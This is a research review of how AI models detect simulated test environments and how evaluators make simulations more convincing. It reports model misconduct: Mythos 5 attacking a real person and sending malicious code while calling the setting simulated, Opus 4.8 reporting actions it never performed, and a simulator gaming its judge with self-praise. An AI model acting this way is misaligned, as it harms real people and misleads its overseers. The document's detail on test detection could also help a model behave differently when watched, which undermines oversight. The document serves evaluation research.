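In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether the services were simulated. This is reasonable in a cybersecurity challenge, because real challenges often simulate parts of the internet. Every model except GPT-6 Astra called the services real more often than simulated. Suspicion of the tool results is more worrying for a research test, because there would be no reason for a real computing cluster's output to be fabricated. In 89% of its runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in fewer than 10%.

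Astra's figure is partly explained by the length of the runs. When Astra used its full allowance, it typically took 146 turns. If the turns were independent, a 1.5% chance of such a statement per turn would produce at least one in 89% of runs of that length. A simulated research project with a hundred or more results would give the model about as many chances to make one.

Suspicion of an alignment test followed a different pattern. The newer Anthropic models suspected one far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. Because the newer models were also more suspicious, Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of this improvement is real.

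A model can also say that something is simulated as an excuse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, they edited the summary of earlier work to make it clearer that the target was a real person. Even with 16 such changes, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, though it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm someone real. In its own tests, Astra sometimes called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. Counting such statements therefore imperfectly measures how fake an environment looks.

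The count also depends on the search method. Souly and colleagues report that Astra's reasoning was so unlike that of earlier models that their tools sometimes missed its remarks when searching a whole transcript at once, so they began checking each message separately. Rates from different years may therefore differ partly because the institute has become better at finding the remarks.

### Making the simulation more convincing

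Astra found real mistakes in the simulation, including a bug in an invented CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots. It also reported mistakes that didn't exist. For example, it claimed that a SHA-256 hash, a string of characters that identifies a file, was synthetic because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64.

In response to such errors, the institute gave the evaluator small programs for things that language models do badly, such as producing hashes. It also told the evaluator to regenerate a faulty response when the tested model complained about it, and allowed extra turns to do so. A simulated training log would benefit from similar help, such as a program that calculates any average the agent asks for.

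Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two more general improvements to Petri in September 2026. In critique refinement, the evaluator drafts a response, and a copy of the tested model explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The evaluator revises the draft, and the copy chooses the better version. The main experiments ran four of these processes in parallel, with two revisions each. The second improvement, DISH, runs the tested model inside the real Claude Code program, or its equivalent from another company, and intercepts its requests, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine and only the responses are invented.

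They measured the realism win rate, which is how often the tested model ranks a simulated transcript as more realistic than a real one. A perfect simulation would score 50%.

| Tested model | Plain Petri | With critique refinement | Coding tasks, plain Petri | Coding tasks, with DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
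| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The gains are consistent, but all the scores remain far below 50%. The scores may also overstate the benefit of critique refinement, because copies of the tested model gave the feedback, chose between the drafts and judged the final transcripts. Critique refinement made models voice suspicion less often, while DISH alone did not.

Many of these scenarios involved unusually high stakes, so the task itself could reveal the test. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and simulated the rest. The best single method still scored below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The 62% accuracy from the institute's first tests would correspond to a win rate of 38%. The two studies used different transcripts and instructions, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that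 newer models recognise an invented environment more easily, even when the request is ordinary.

As the evaluator made its responses more realistic, it also strayed from the scenario it was supposed to create. With GPT-5.5, a score for keeping to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop came from GPT-5.5's feedback, which took the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a research test, the same process might remove the failed run that the agent was supposed to report.

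Longer simulations may be harder to make convincing. For comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount of money on giving the evaluator 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The branches they selected were three to five times as long as the ordinary tests. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic branches scored about the same as plain Petri, and the researchers think their length could be the reason. Long sessions were still useful because they gave Opus 4.8 more opportunity to report actions it had not performed, which it did more often when critique refinement produced longer workflows.

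### What simulators get right and wrong

A score for a whole transcript does not show which parts are wrong. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) graded simulators one response at a time. The researchers trained language models to predict what a terminal, a search engine or another tool would return, mainly so that other agents could practise in the simulation. Their benchmark has 2,170 moments from real agent sessions. A judge model compares each prediction with the real output and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and completeness.

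The judge does not require everything to match:

- Output that follows from the commands, such as the contents of a file or the result of a calculation, must match exactly.
- Details of the machine that existed beforehand, such as software versions, need only the right format and a plausible value.
- Timestamps, process numbers and memory addresses need only the right format and a value in a valid range.

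The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest average score, 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Three judge models all rated format and consistency highest and factual accuracy lowest. This pattern is dangerous in a research test because the agent may readily accept a false result that looks right and fits with the rest of the output.

The simulators can track earlier state very accurately. In one session, Qwen-AgentWorld had to predict the size of a file it had displayed several turns earlier. It counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and got the correct answer, 53 bytes. In another, it kept the same user identifier through nine successive calls to a workspace app. Zuo and colleagues also tested this kind of memory with small programs that check, for example, whether a file still has its new contents when the agent reads it later.

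The model can count 53 characters in writing, but it cannot run a training job that way. In one example, a command set the seed of a random number generator to 42. The seed fully determines the numbers that follow, but the model recognised that it could not calculate them and produced output in the right format instead. A training run poses the same problem on a much larger scale, and the model cannot work out the loss the run would reach, however careful it is with earlier text.

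The lenient timestamp rule can miss contradictions in compressed experiments. A log can have valid timestamps even if it shows 40,000 training steps finishing in two minutes. The consistency score might reflect the contradiction, but the timestamp rule does not require this. An evaluator who chooses a simulator by its overall score would still need to check separately that the dates, step counts and training speed agree.

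Training can also leave traces in a simulator's output. During training, Qwen-AgentWorld began adding remarks that praised its own output, such as that an operation had completed with every field correct, because these raised the judge's scores. Zuo and colleagues countered this with exact-match rules and automatic checks. They also tried rewarding the simulator whenever a judge classified its output as plausibly real, much like a discriminator test. The simulator hardly improved, because the judge's verdicts were unreliable when the real and simulated outputs were nearly identical.

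A trained simulator has one clear advantage over a recording because it can follow instructions about what should go wrong. One of the prompts instructs it to let a software installation finish downloading and then fail because the disk is full, with later commands showing the disk at 100%. An evaluator could presumably also ask for a training job that hangs, to test whether the agent notices that the log has stopped.

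### Results, durations and dates as reasons for suspicion

There is very little evidence that agents recognise a simulation by its experiment results or timing. No model in the studies described here gives a training result, a loss curve or the duration of a job as its reason for suspecting a test. In the institute's research-assistant tests, the reasons models give concern the stakes of the work.

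The nearest cases come from the investigation of the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models directly whether the person Mythos 5 had attacked was real, and listed the bad reasons they gave for thinking not. Several involved time or numbers:

| Reason given | Share of answers | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved their own code changes within about a minute | 45% | This is normal for someone working with an AI assistant |
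| The software had only a few, suspiciously even downloads | 43% | Such small numbers prove almost nothing |
| The date was in 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |
| Independent sources agreed on the date | 1% | Agreement is evidence against a simulation |

These answers show that models can treat a date or a short interval as a sign of simulation, though the conclusion was false each time because the person was real. The models were also answering a direct question in a cybersecurity test, so their answers do not show that an agent working on a research project would become suspicious for these reasons without being asked.

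The answers about the date suggest a problem for simulated clocks. A model may treat any date well after its training data as strange, even the true one. Moving the clock forward could make this worse, and making the dates perfectly consistent might not help, since a few answers gave consistency itself as a reason for suspicion.

Agents may notice these cues despite the lack of examples. The institute searched for remarks about testing and simulation, but a model can make such remarks without giving a reason, and it can notice a flaw without writing about it. More importantly, none of these tests gave an agent a long training project with a deliberately flawed result. An evaluator could run two versions of the same simulated project, one in which a 3.5-day training run takes 3.5 days on the agent's clock and one in which it ends after a minute, and compare how often the agent becomes suspicious.
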